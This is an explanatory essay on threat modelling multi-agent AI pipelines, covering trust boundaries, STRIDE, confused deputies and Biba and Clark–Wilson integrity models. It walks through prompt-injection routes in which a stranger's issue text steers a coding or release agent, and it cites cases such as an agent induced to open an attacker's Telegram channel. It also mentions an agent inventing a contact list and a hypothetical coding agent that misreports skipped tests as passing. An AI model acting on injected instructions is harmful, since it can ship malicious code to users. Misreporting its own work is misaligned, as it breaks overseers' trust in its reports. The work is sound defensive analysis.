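# Threat modelling of agent-to-agent communication: trust boundaries and who can write to a shared queue

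## Agent pipelines, handoff messages and trust boundaries

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to find out how an attacker or bad luck could make it fail, and what its owners should do about that. It developed around conventional software, but security engineers now also apply it to AI agents that pass work to one another, often through channels that other people can also write to.

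An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read inputs and act through tools, such as a file editor or a command line. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe how an agent works as a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. So when an agent opens a file, the model receives whatever somebody wrote there before it plans the next step.

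Several agents or scripts form a pipeline when the output of one becomes the input of another. A channel is any place where one party leaves text or files that another later reads. A handoff message is the text, file or record that one agent uses to pass work to the next. Channels need not look like messaging systems. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that had connected agents on purpose, but noted that agents working for different people could still encounter each other in documents, calendars and codebases.

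They also retell a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for it. The empty file worked as a message between agents even though no attacker was involved.

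### An example pipeline

The maintainers of an open-source project might run three agents on a public code-hosting site. The triage agent reads issues (bug reports and requests that people post) and writes a task file to a shared folder for each one worth acting on. The coding agent reads the task files, edits the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description. The release agent reads pull requests, merges those that pass the project's automated tests, and publishes new versions of the package to a public registry. To publish, it uses a token, a secret string that identifies an upload as coming from the project.

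| Channel | Who runs it | Who normally puts text there | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | The hosting site, under the maintainers' settings | Members of the public, maintainers | The triage agent |
| Task folder | The maintainers | The triage agent, sometimes a maintainer or a script | The coding agent |
| Pull requests | The hosting site, under the maintainers' settings | The coding agent, outside contributors | The release agent, maintainers |
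| Package registry | A separate organisation | The release agent | Everyone who installs the package |

The issue tracker and the task folder are both shared queues because they hold pending work and more than one party can write to them. Permissions increase along the pipeline. Strangers, who have the fewest, write at the start. The triage agent can do little more than save a text file, while the release agent can change software on the computers of people who have never heard of the project.

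### Principals and trust boundaries

A principal is a person, service or agent that holds its own identity and permissions. Reid and colleagues reserve the word for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies it at every layer, from the human user through the agents to the tools they call. The narrower usage keeps responsibility with people, but the wider one works better for tracing messages, because the triage agent and the release agent can do very different things even though they answer to the same maintainers.

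Surapani and colleagues also distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows it. People tend to confuse the two, but an agent with a valid token may still lack the authority for a particular action.

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties with different permissions or different reliability. Microsoft's developer guide *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as one example, and warns that data crossing such a boundary may need to be validated or stopped there. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's methods, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of a system diagram, because people trust one another for some purposes and not for others.

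Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* lists four things engineers may mean by "trust boundary": levels of trust, assumptions about what attackers can do, facts about where software runs, and the separation of principals by some control. The last sounds the most practical because it gives the analyst a control to look for, but it excludes places with no control, which the analyst most needs to find. Microsoft's *threat modeling once again* avoids this problem by always placing a boundary between elements at different privilege levels, and sometimes between elements at the same level. By that test, there is a boundary between the public and the triage agent even if nothing guards it, and another between the triage agent and the coding agent even though the same people run both.

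### Four questions and six kinds of threat

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises threat modelling around four questions: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did the team do a good job? A team can respond to a threat by removing it, reducing it, passing the risk to someone else or accepting it. *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, softens the last question to whether the team did a good enough job. Shostack has reservations about this change because "good enough" is hard to assess and draws attention away from the long term.

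Shostack also chooses the words "working on" deliberately. He argues that a team that asks what it is building will feel obliged to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, and will keep reopening old decisions. That is sensible advice for most teams, but in a pipeline, a team responsible only for the coding agent could leave the issue tracker out of its analysis. Hernan and colleagues point out that threats frequently appear only when someone joins systems, because the join breaks an assumption that one of the parts relied on. Taken alone, the triage agent writes harmless text files and the coding agent carries out the task files other agents write. Shostack acknowledges such threats but replies that the wider a team's view becomes, the smaller the share of its findings it can act on. A fair compromise is for each team to include at least the sources of its own agent's input,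 however far upstream.

STRIDE is a common checklist for identifying what can go wrong. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set it out for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. The letters stand for six kinds of threat, and Hernan and colleagues pair each with the security property it endangers.

| Threat | Property at stake | In the example pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider saves a task file under the triage agent's name. |
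| Tampering | Integrity | Someone rewrites a task file after the triage agent has saved it. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Agents and maintainers share one account, so whoever deleted a task can deny it. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The triage agent quotes a private security report in a public comment. |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of junk issues keeps real bug reports from the coding agent. |
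| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A stranger who may only post issues causes the release agent to publish a new version. |

Kohnfelder and Garg place replay, re-sending a genuine old message, under spoofing, along with forged email. The STRIDE categories overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes, and successful elevation of privilege will often lead to tampering as well. Which label an analyst picks matters little, as long as the threat is listed.

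Which part of the system the analyst examines matters more. Hernan and colleagues check data stores, such as the task folder, for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and check only running programs for all six threats. A reviewer who examined only the folder would therefore not check for elevation of privilege. This does no harm with conventional software, because a text file can't raise anyone's privileges until a program mishandles it, and the reviewer will examine that program later. The same is true of an agent, except that an agent can mishandle the file without having a bug in the usual sense.

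Researchers have had to extend STRIDE to apply it to agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, splits tampering into a prompt side and an execution side because an attacker's data can enter through either the code that assembles the prompt or the code that dispatches tools and loads skills. The word "tampering" still fits the prompt side poorly when nobody has altered anything.

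### What changes when a language model reads the message

Suppose a task file has three fields: a priority, a file name and a description. A conventional script that sorts tasks reads the priority and copies the description without interpreting it, so an instruction in the description has no effect on the script. The coding agent reads the description to find out what to do.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this difference is hard to eliminate. In SQL injection, a much older attack, someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret it as a command. A language model has no such separation. Developers put their instructions and the outside content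 into a single prompt, and the model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything so far. Developers can reduce the risk by marking the outside content as data or training the model to give it less weight, but David C doubts that anything will solve the problem completely.

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent treats as instructions, although the text's author has no authority to instruct it. The injection is indirect when the author has no access to the system but writes something that the system later processes. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the screening model to approve it.

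The difficulty for a pipeline is that the coding agent should act on some of what strangers write. An issue that asks for a fix to a crash on empty input is an instruction from outside, and a welcome one. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, try to draw the line formally. Take an action *a* and the inputs that the agent followed in choosing it. The case counts as indirect prompt injection when both of these hold:

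- some source *s* of those inputs is not authenticated (*s* ∉ *S*_auth);
- the action does not serve the user's task (*H*(*a*) = 0, where *H* is 1 for actions that serve the task and 0 for the rest).

An instruction on a recipe website for a cooking agent to bake at 350°F passes because baking serves the task, but an instruction in an email for a summarising agent to send all customer data to an outside address does not. *H* is an idealised function that real systems can only approximate with rules or another model's judgement.

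The definition handles the clear cases well but is weaker on a subtler example from the same paper. A recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and an agent ordering the ingredients uses that card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, even though paying serves the task, because only the user should choose the card. Yet the source-authorization condition in their combined formula permits an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would allow the payment. Their verdict seems right, and the condition seems too lenient. In the pipeline, the corresponding case is an issue that proposes fixing the crash by switching to a library the reporter owns. The switch may fix the crash, but a stranger has no authority to choose the project's dependencies.

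### Spoofing, tampering and injection compared

Suppose the coding agent opens a task file that asks for the crash fix and for an extra line in the build script that downloads a program from an unfamiliar address. The extra request could have arrived in three ways. In spoofing, somebody who had gained access to the folder created the file and put the triage agent's name on it. In tampering, the triage agent wrote the file without the extra request, and somebody added it afterwards. In prompt injection, only the triage agent wrote to the file, but it included a request that a stranger had put in an issue, among the steps for reproducing the crash.

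Checking the sender exposes the spoofed file, and comparing the file with what the triage agent originally wrote exposes the altered one. The injected request passes both checks because the triage agent wrote it and nobody has changed it since. A valid signature would not help either, because a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission" (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026, *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*).

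The literature sometimes blurs the distinction between who sends a message and where its content comes from. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rightly distinguishes older message tampering, which violates protocol-level integrity, from attacks on a message's meaning. But it attributes the success of the newer attacks to the lack of cryptographic authentication between agents, which explains only forged and altered messages. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) defines an agent's trust boundary as the set of other agents that may send it messages. By that definition, only the triage agent is inside the coding agent's boundary, yet the stranger's words still reach the coding agent through the triage agent's messages. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) comes closer to the problem by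 noting that a message between agents can carry control as well as information.

Surapani and colleagues suggest drawing two graphs to keep authority separate from content. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can flow. The graphs differ for the injected task file because its authority comes from the maintainers, while part of its wording comes from a stranger.

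### The confused deputy

When the coding agent adds the stranger's line to the build script, it uses its own permission to make a change the stranger isn't allowed to make. A program that does this is called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains the term with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system allowed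 the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received the licence. Noticing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user without permission for the billing file would have had no capability to pass to the compiler.

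The coding agent is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The maintainers give it its account, but it takes its task from a file that can include text from strangers. The compiler differed in that it took a file name from the user at a known point, so a designer could attach authority to that one argument. With an agent, almost any sentence in the input may steer almost any later action. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks designers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. Hardy's remedy is still useful for agents in one respect, because it never relied on the compiler's judgement. If the coding agent's account cannot modify the build script, nothing in the task file can make the agent change it.

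Later authors use the term "confused deputy" more narrowly or more broadly. Siu and colleagues confine it to an authenticated user who asks for something beyond that user's own permissions, such as an employee who gets an agent to list everybody's salary. By that definition the stranger's issue is only an injection, since the stranger is not the coding agent's user. Reid and colleagues apply the term between agents, when one without a permission asks another that has it and the second assumes the request is authorised. The broader use suits a pipeline and separates the confused deputy from prompt injection, which often occurs with it. Prompt injection concerns how someone's words come to act as instructions, while the confused deputy concerns whose permissions those instructions then use. For example, a contributor who may assign tasks but not publish could openly ask the release agent for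 a new version. If the agent complied, it would be a confused deputy even though the request contained no hidden text.

Reid and colleagues conclude that output from an upstream agent does not prove authorisation. In the example, the triage agent cannot change code and the coding agent cannot publish, so a stranger's sentence can reach the publishing token only if each agent in turn treats the previous agent's output as a legitimate request. The stranger can then write indirectly to the task folder, although no permission setting grants that access.

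## How to find the trust boundaries in a pipeline

For every channel in a pipeline, an analyst needs to find two groups of writers. Direct writers are the principals with permission to write to the channel. Indirect writers, like the stranger in the task folder example, lack that permission, but an agent that reads their text can pass it into the channel.

A small team can find both groups on paper:

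1. List the agents, scripts, channels and credentials.
2. Draw every read and every write as an arrow.
3. Mark each point where permissions or reliability change.
4. List the direct writers of each channel.
5. Add the indirect writers.
6. For each agent, compare the least trusted writer of what it reads with what the agent has authority to do.

### Drawing the pipeline

Engineers usually draw this kind of picture as a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists four kinds of element in these diagrams: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In the example, members of the public are external entities, the three agents are processes, and the task folder is a data store.

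People tend to forget channels more than agents. The issue tracker, the task folder, the pull requests and the package registry are obvious from any description of the example, but the code itself is a fifth channel that is easy to miss. The coding agent reads source files, including comments, before it edits them, and the release agent changes those files whenever it merges a pull request. Memory is also easy to miss. Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, a set of slides for the TROOPERS security conference, points out that a summary from one user's session on Tuesday can become context for another user's session on Friday. If any of the three agents kept notes between runs, the notes file would need its own place in the diagram. Schneider also counts tool descriptions as input, because a model reads them to decide which tool to call.

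Credentials belong on the list because they determine how many principals there really are. Reid and colleagues discuss service accounts that several principals share, mainly because investigators then can't tell who was responsible for an action. Sharing also changes the map, because if the triage agent and the release agent ran under one account, the triage agent could publish packages, whatever the diagram showed. A script that tidies the task folder under a maintainer's account adds no new principal.

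The arrows should show what each agent is permitted to do, even if it usually does less. Suppose the coding agent marks each task as finished by editing the task's file. It normally changes one line, but the same permission lets it rewrite any task in the folder, so it counts as a writer.

Deciding where to draw the boundaries takes more judgement. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) analyses a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries, including separate ones for the user, the orchestrator and the interaction with the language model. It treats flows across a boundary as possible attack paths and assumes that flows inside one are secure "due to mutual trust". Separating the orchestrator from the model is sensible, but the assumption means that flows inside a boundary go unexamined. If the maintainers drew a single boundary around their three agents because they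 run all of them, the analysis would omit both handoffs.

Schneider's rule is stricter. He divides an agent system into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents) and treats every handoff between zones as a trust boundary. It is also worth marking every handoff between agents, even where both agents have the same permissions. One agent may run a weaker model than the next or produce output that no test checks, and an unnecessary mark adds only a few minutes of review.

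### Calculating the writers

Write D(c) for the direct writers of a channel c, and W(c) for all its writers, direct and indirect. W(c) consists of D(c) together with W(r) for every channel r read by an agent that writes to c. Because W appears on both sides of that definition, the analyst works it out in passes:

- W₀(c) = D(c)
- Wₖ₊₁(c) = D(c) ∪ ⋃ { Wₖ(r) : some agent in D(c) reads r }

The calculation ends when a pass adds nobody to any channel. With n channels, at most n − 1 passes can add anyone, because the shortest route to a channel never visits any channel twice. A script that copies free text counts as an agent in this calculation.

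The writer calculation is an application of taint analysis, not a published theorem about agents. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing as an established technique that tags each piece of data with its origin when it enters a system and keeps the tag through every later stage. The writer calculation follows permissions rather than the actual data movements that a tracing tool follows, so an analyst can do it before the pipeline has processed any messages.

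In the example, the inputs to the calculation are as follows.

| Channel | Direct writers | What the agents among them read |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | The public, two maintainers, the triage agent (which can comment) | Issues |
| Task folder | The triage agent, the coding agent, two maintainers | Issues, task files, code |
| Pull requests | The public, two maintainers, the coding agent | Task files, code |
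| Code | Two maintainers, the release agent | Pull requests, code |
| Package registry | The release agent | Pull requests, code |

The task folder has four direct writers. One of them, the triage agent, reads issues, so the first pass adds everyone who can write an issue. On a public repository, that means anyone with an account on the hosting site. The first pass also adds the release agent, because the coding agent reads code that the release agent has merged.

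The pull requests reveal a shorter route that needs no calculation at all. Outsiders can open pull requests themselves, so the release agent already reads strangers' text directly. Suppose the maintainers notice this and have ordinary software discard every pull request and comment except those from their own accounts and the coding agent's. The pull requests that the release agent sees now have three direct writers, all of them approved. Starting again from there, the public's reach grows like this:

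| Pass | Channels that gain the public as a writer |
|---|---|
| Start | Issue tracker |
| 1 | Task folder |
| 2 | Pull requests that the release agent sees |
| 3 | Code, package registry |
| 4 | None |

The maintainers have closed one route but left the other open. The open route runs entirely through accounts they trust, so a review of the new access list would have found no problem.

### Comparing writers with authority

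It remains to set the least trusted writer of each agent's input beside the most damaging thing the agent could do.

| Agent | Least trusted writer of its input | Most damaging thing it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Anyone with an account | Save a misleading task file |
| Coding agent | Anyone with an account | Propose a harmful change to the code |
| Release agent | Anyone with an account | Publish a harmful version to everyone who installs the package |

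Every row has the same entry in the middle column, so the gap widens only because the agents' authority grows. The maintainers should start with the release agent, even though it is furthest from the public in the diagram.

Schneider describes the same pattern in a customer-service system with four agents. The triage agent talks to customers, a second agent looks up information, the transaction agent changes accounts and moves money, and a supervisor handles approvals and keeps the logs. The most exposed agent can reach the most privileged one through ordinary messages, which Schneider calls a trust bridge. In his scenario, a customer's hidden instruction leads to an unauthorised account change, and the supervisor logs the change as legitimate because every agent followed the protocol. He advises trusting another agent no more than the worst input it receives.

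The comparison also affects severity scores. Many security teams use CVSS, a standard formula whose inputs include the privileges an attacker needs beforehand. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, gives an example of an attack that wastes a model's tokens, where the score rises when the privileges required change from high to none. An analyst who looked only at D(c) for the task folder would record that an attack on the coding agent requires write access to the folder. An analyst who also looked at W(c) might find that a free account on the hosting site is enough.

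### What the calculation gets wrong

W(c) contains everyone whose text could reach a channel, and it usually overestimates their influence. The triage agent ignores some issues and summarises others, so a stranger's sentence may not survive into the task file, let alone the pull request. The calculation also doesn't measure how much information gets through. If each task file held only an issue number and a priority from one to five, the public would remain in W(c) for the folder, even though a stranger could influence little more than the choice of a number. The calculation also leaves out the order of events. An agent that writes to one channel before it reads another can't carry text from the second to the first, but the calculation still includes that path.

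Membership of W(c) is therefore a reason to examine a route, but does not by itself show a vulnerability. Absence is more informative, because if the diagram is complete and the public is not in W(c), no chain of agents can carry a stranger's text to that channel.

The completeness condition is hard to meet, though, because the analysis misses anyone who writes through an unlisted channel. It also misses people whose text is carried by hand, such as whoever wrote an issue that a maintainer pastes into a task file. Treating people as carriers would put almost everyone in almost every set of writers, and the project presumably expects its maintainers to read what they paste. But if a maintainer approves many summaries without reading them, the analyst should probably treat that maintainer as a script that passes text along unchecked.

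### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba developed the idea of tracking low-quality information through a computer system in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computers already had rules about who could read secrets, and Biba wanted comparable rules about who could alter data. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, but military logistics depend on its accuracy in an emergency, so its secrecy level doesn't indicate how much protection it needs from changes.

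Biba distinguished direct threats, in which someone writes to protected data, from indirect ones, in which the victim uses data or programs that someone malicious has prepared. He compared the first to attacking a person with a knife and the second to poisoning their food. To stop an indirect attack, a system has to identify both the original source of the information and the path it took.

He defined such a path as a sequence of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and a sequence of subjects s₁, …, sₙ, in which each subject sᵢ observes oᵢ and modifies oᵢ₊₁. Objects hold information and subjects are active programs, so channels are objects and agents are subjects. The issue tracker, the triage agent, the task folder, the coding agent and the pull requests form such a path. A principal belongs to W(c) when it can write directly to c, or to a channel from which such a path leads to c.

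Biba's low-water-mark policy gives every subject and object an integrity level, il, and imposes two rules on reading and writing:

- when subject s observes object o, its level becomes min(il(s), il(o));
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

It follows that if information can travel from o₁ to oₙ₊₁, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). After a subject reads an object, its integrity level is no higher than the object's, and it can write only at its own level or below, so the level never rises along the path.

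This would protect the task folder but stop the pipeline from working. If issues have level 1, the folder has level 2 and the triage agent starts at level 2, the agent drops to level 1 when it reads its first issue and can no longer save a task file. Biba admitted that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", since a subject could cut off its own access to objects it needed and would have to restart to recover. Restarting the triage agent for each issue would not help, because it has to read the issue and write the task in the same run.

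Biba also considered a looser ring policy, in which levels stay fixed and subjects may read anything but write only at their own level or below. The subject must then check what it reads, and Biba expected developers to verify that the program did so. Most of the risk in the example pipeline arises because the maintainers can restrict what the coding agent writes but cannot verify that its model will handle every possible task file properly.

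The closest ancestor of the writer calculation is Biba's integrity audit policy, a variant that blocks nothing. Each subject and object carries a corruption level, cl. When a subject reads an object, the subject's level becomes min(cl(s), cl(o)), and when it writes to one, the object's level becomes that same minimum. An object's level is therefore the lowest integrity level of any information that could have been used to modify it. W(c) keeps the writers' names instead of a single number, which is more helpful when the maintainers want to know which route to close. The audit has the same bias, since its levels can only fall, and Biba noted that tracing the data actually used in each change would give a more precise value.

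Biba also observed that on Multics, the operating system he was working with, anyone who could modify a directory could grant themselves access to everything beneath it. He suggested a utility that would list every user who might gain access to an object, not only those who already had it. By that standard, D(c), the list of direct writers, should include whoever administers the storage service that holds the task folder. He also observed that a mechanism that protects only whole files cannot enforce a policy about parts of them. Similarly, if the maintainers keep their own tasks in a subfolder that no agent can write to, the analyst should treat it as a separate channel; otherwise the analysis will wrongly show that the public can influence it.

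### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Ten years later, Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, started from business computing, where the main concern is that nobody corrupts the accounts. In their model, only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change protected data, called constrained data items. A procedure that accepts unconstrained input, such as something a customer typed, must turn every possible value into valid data or reject it. The model also separates duties, so that one person cannot both set up a transaction and approve it.

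This gives the pipeline a legitimate way to turn a stranger's report into a trusted task, which the low-water-mark policy lacks. The triage agent is the natural candidate for the transformation procedure, but it could not be certified because certification has to hold for every possible input, and an issue can contain any text. A short script could be certified if it accepted only an issue number and one of five priorities. But the coding agent would still have to get the description of the bug from somewhere, and if it opened the issue to read it, the issue tracker would become one of its own inputs. The restriction therefore works only for the part of the task that fits into the script's fields.

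### What OWASP and MAESTRO add

The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) is from OWASP, a non-profit best known among developers for its lists of common web security flaws. The guide takes OWASP's existing catalogue of threats to agents and applies it to systems of several agents working together. The catalogue has fifteen core entries, which MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* reproduces. Identity spoofing covers stolen and replayed tokens, agent communication poisoning covers corrupted messages and shared data stores, and human attacks on multi-agent systems cover crafted requests and confused deputies.

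The stranger's issue fits at least three entries because it manipulates the coding agent's goal through prompt injection, poisons the communication between two agents, and is a human attack on the whole system. Shared names help a team compare its findings with other people's and look up countermeasures, but they are less useful for finding the route. Schneider makes this complaint about a newer OWASP list of ten risks to agents, calling it a checklist with no map unless analysts also work out where in the system to look.

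MAESTRO comes closer to providing a map. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed it for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as a way to examine agent systems in seven layers:

1. foundation models;
2. data operations;
3. agent frameworks;
4. deployment and infrastructure;
5. evaluation and observability;
6. security and compliance;
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and one another.

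The layers are most useful for completing the inventory. In the example, an analyst might well think of the task folder, which belongs with data operations, and forget the logs. Huang lists the poisoning of monitoring data among the threats to the observability layer. If the coding agent reads test logs to find out why a build failed, the log is a channel, and any code under test can write to it. Checking the framework layer in the same way would identify the people who write the libraries that the agents' own software relies on.

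The analyst still has to identify the trust boundaries. Trust boundary analysis is the fourth of ten phases in a public playbook for MAESTRO, and it requires users to supply definitions of the trust zones, descriptions of what crosses between them and the security controls at each boundary. A team that has never traced the writers of its task folder doesn't know these things, so the writer calculation fits naturally before that phase.

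The playbook also lists twelve "blindspot" threats, which it labels as outside the official OWASP list. Two of them can make a map out of date, because a tool's description may change after users approve it, or an agent's permissions may change between the check and the action. The analyst should redo the calculation when an arrow or an account changes.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, compared the guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed further categories. Three of their proposals matter for shared queues:

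- In unsafe delegation escalation, an agent inherits permissions that nobody meant it to have, as when an agent that should only check work starts carrying it out. This would change D(c) without anyone editing an access list.
- In multi-agent context confusion, an agent fails to keep apart messages from agents with different roles, for instance on a shared message board.
- In trust misuse between legitimate agents, an agent misreports its own work to another. The authors consider this one partly covered already.

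The last of these can happen without an outsider. The coding agent might write in a pull request that all the tests passed when it had skipped one, and the release agent might believe it. The coding agent is a direct and authorised writer, so nothing in W(c) looks unusual. An analyst would examine this channel only because of the mark for a change in reliability.

### Whether STRIDE is enough for agents

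Huang calls STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it needs significant additions for agents. He says it omits data poisoning and attacks on machine-learning models, struggles with autonomous behaviour and doesn't explicitly consider interactions between agents. *ASTRIDE* (2025) also argues that traditional frameworks don't effectively capture prompt injection or opaque communication between agents. It adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE and uses AI models to produce a threat model directly from an architecture diagram.

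The example pipeline may not need a new threat category. If a stranger's issue leads the release agent to publish a harmful version, STRIDE already covers that as elevation of privilege. But analysts who follow the usual scheme do not look for elevation of privilege in a data store such as the task folder.

The analyst can fix this by treating text as something that can carry commands. Every arrow from a channel into an agent is then checked as a place where a writer might be issuing them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* comes close to this. For each STRIDE threat it keeps, the audit records which boundary is involved, what attacker-controlled data crosses it and what privileged operation lies downstream. For the prompt side of tampering, that operation is the model treating the text as a trusted instruction. *LLM in the Middle* also keeps the six STRIDE categories but adapts their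 meanings to language models.

Biba had already made a related simplification, treating permission to execute a file as equivalent to permission to observe it, because a program gets its instructions by reading them. For an agent, permission to observe a file is also equivalent to permission to execute it, since any text the agent can read may become an instruction.

Someone who sides with Huang could reply that a framework whose categories need new meanings has not really survived, but this is partly a dispute about names. A more substantial problem is that checking elements one at a time doesn't reveal a route that runs through several of them. Schneider argues that component-based threat modelling often treats attacks as isolated events, while attackers carry them out in stages, but he still keeps STRIDE for the individual components. Keeping it seems right, because the writer calculation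 finds the route and STRIDE then provides the questions to ask at each arrow along it.

Huang's objection is much stronger where there is no attacker. He mentions agents that collude to manipulate prices, which is neither spoofing nor tampering, however carefully the analyst treats text. Nor do those categories cover the coding agent that overstated its test results, or the AI Village agents that took an empty file as proof of a contact list. STRIDE is adequate for forged, altered or injected handoffs once the analyst recognises that text can control the agent reading it, but it offers little help with honest mistakes that agents pass to one another.

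### Pipelines that cross organisations

So far the maintainers have been able to list every agent and see what it reads. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, sort multi-agent systems into tiers by how far this is possible. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, the agents have no common authority. A system's tier depends on the weakest governance between any two interacting agents, so adding a single outside agent can change it.

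They warn that organisations may place a system in the singular tier by mistake because they expect a person on the other side. If a customer or supplier uses an agent instead, the system gains a member that the organisation doesn't control. This could easily happen in the example pipeline, since anyone may have an agent write their bug report, and the triage agent would then be reading another agent's output.

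Reid and colleagues' federated tier includes open-source projects whose contributors use their own agents, because everyone is subject to the same licence, contribution agreement and maintainer review. That is reasonable for pull requests but harder to defend for the issue tracker, where a stranger may have accepted only the hosting site's terms of use. The same project can therefore operate in two tiers, so its maintainers should judge each channel separately.

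In practice, the calculation is difficult because of what Reid and colleagues call cross-organisational opacity. Suppose the coding agent also reads security notices written by another organisation's agent. To work out W(r) for those notices, the maintainers would need to know what that agent reads, but they can't inspect its design or configuration, and its owner keeps the logs. Federated partners could agree to share the missing information. Reid and colleagues suggest several measures, including a joint map of the data that crosses organisational lines and taint tags that stay attached through each handoff. The map is meant for privacy and contractual obligations, but it would work equally well for tracing writers.

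Without such an agreement, the cautious choice is to set W(r) to everyone. This is crude because it treats a careful partner the same as an anonymous forum, but it matches Reid and colleagues' advice to assume, in open environments, that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first.

Even a correct map can become wrong while the agents are running. Reid and colleagues use the term substrate escape for when someone induces an agent to act over channels that its owner does not govern. They cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which used prompt injection to make an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, add a new chat connection. The agent then accepted Telegram messages from a bot that the attacker controlled, over a channel that would be missing from any map drawn before the attack. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting agents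 to an approved list of services and treating any address that a counterparty supplies as content, never as an instruction to connect. These restrictions also keep the map accurate, provided that software outside the model enforces them.

Published permissions may be wrong too on channels that somebody else runs. According to a disclosure that Reid and colleagues cite, Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, let people edit any existing post without logging in. Anyone on the internet was therefore a direct writer to every post, regardless of its named author, and could change the text after a reader had checked it.

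## Who can write to an issue, a shared folder or a message queue

The writer calculation starts from D(c), the list of direct writers of each channel, which the maintainers have to take from the rules of the system that holds the channel. If the example project is on GitHub, GitHub's permission rules determine who can write to the issues, the pull requests and the code. The task folder might be a directory on a server or a folder in a cloud drive, and a larger project might use a message queue instead.

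### GitHub roles

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from least to most access: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Strangers have no role on a public repository but can still do many things there. The table gives the lowest role that allows each action. A fork is someone's own copy of a repository, from which they can propose changes to the original.

| Action | Public repository | Private repository |
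|---|---|---|
| Open an issue | Anyone with an account, by default | Read |
| Comment on an issue or pull request | Anyone with an account, by default | Read |
| Edit someone else's issue or comment | Write | Write |
| Apply a label | Triage | Triage |
| Open a pull request from a fork | Anyone with an account, by default | Read, if the owners allow forks |
| Push a branch | Write | Write |

Making a repository private keeps strangers out, but more people may still have access than the maintainers expect. An organisation's owners can set a base permission that applies to every member, so in a company that sets it to Read, every employee can write directly to the issue tracker.

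The largest increase in access is from Triage to Write. An agent with Triage can label, close and assign issues, but it can't change anyone else's words. With Write it can also edit or delete other people's comments, push code, merge pull requests, and change workflows and the secrets they use. The triage agent needs only the Triage role. The coding agent has to push branches, and giving it Write for that would also give it all those other powers. It could instead work from a fork, as outsiders do, and would then need no write access to the project.

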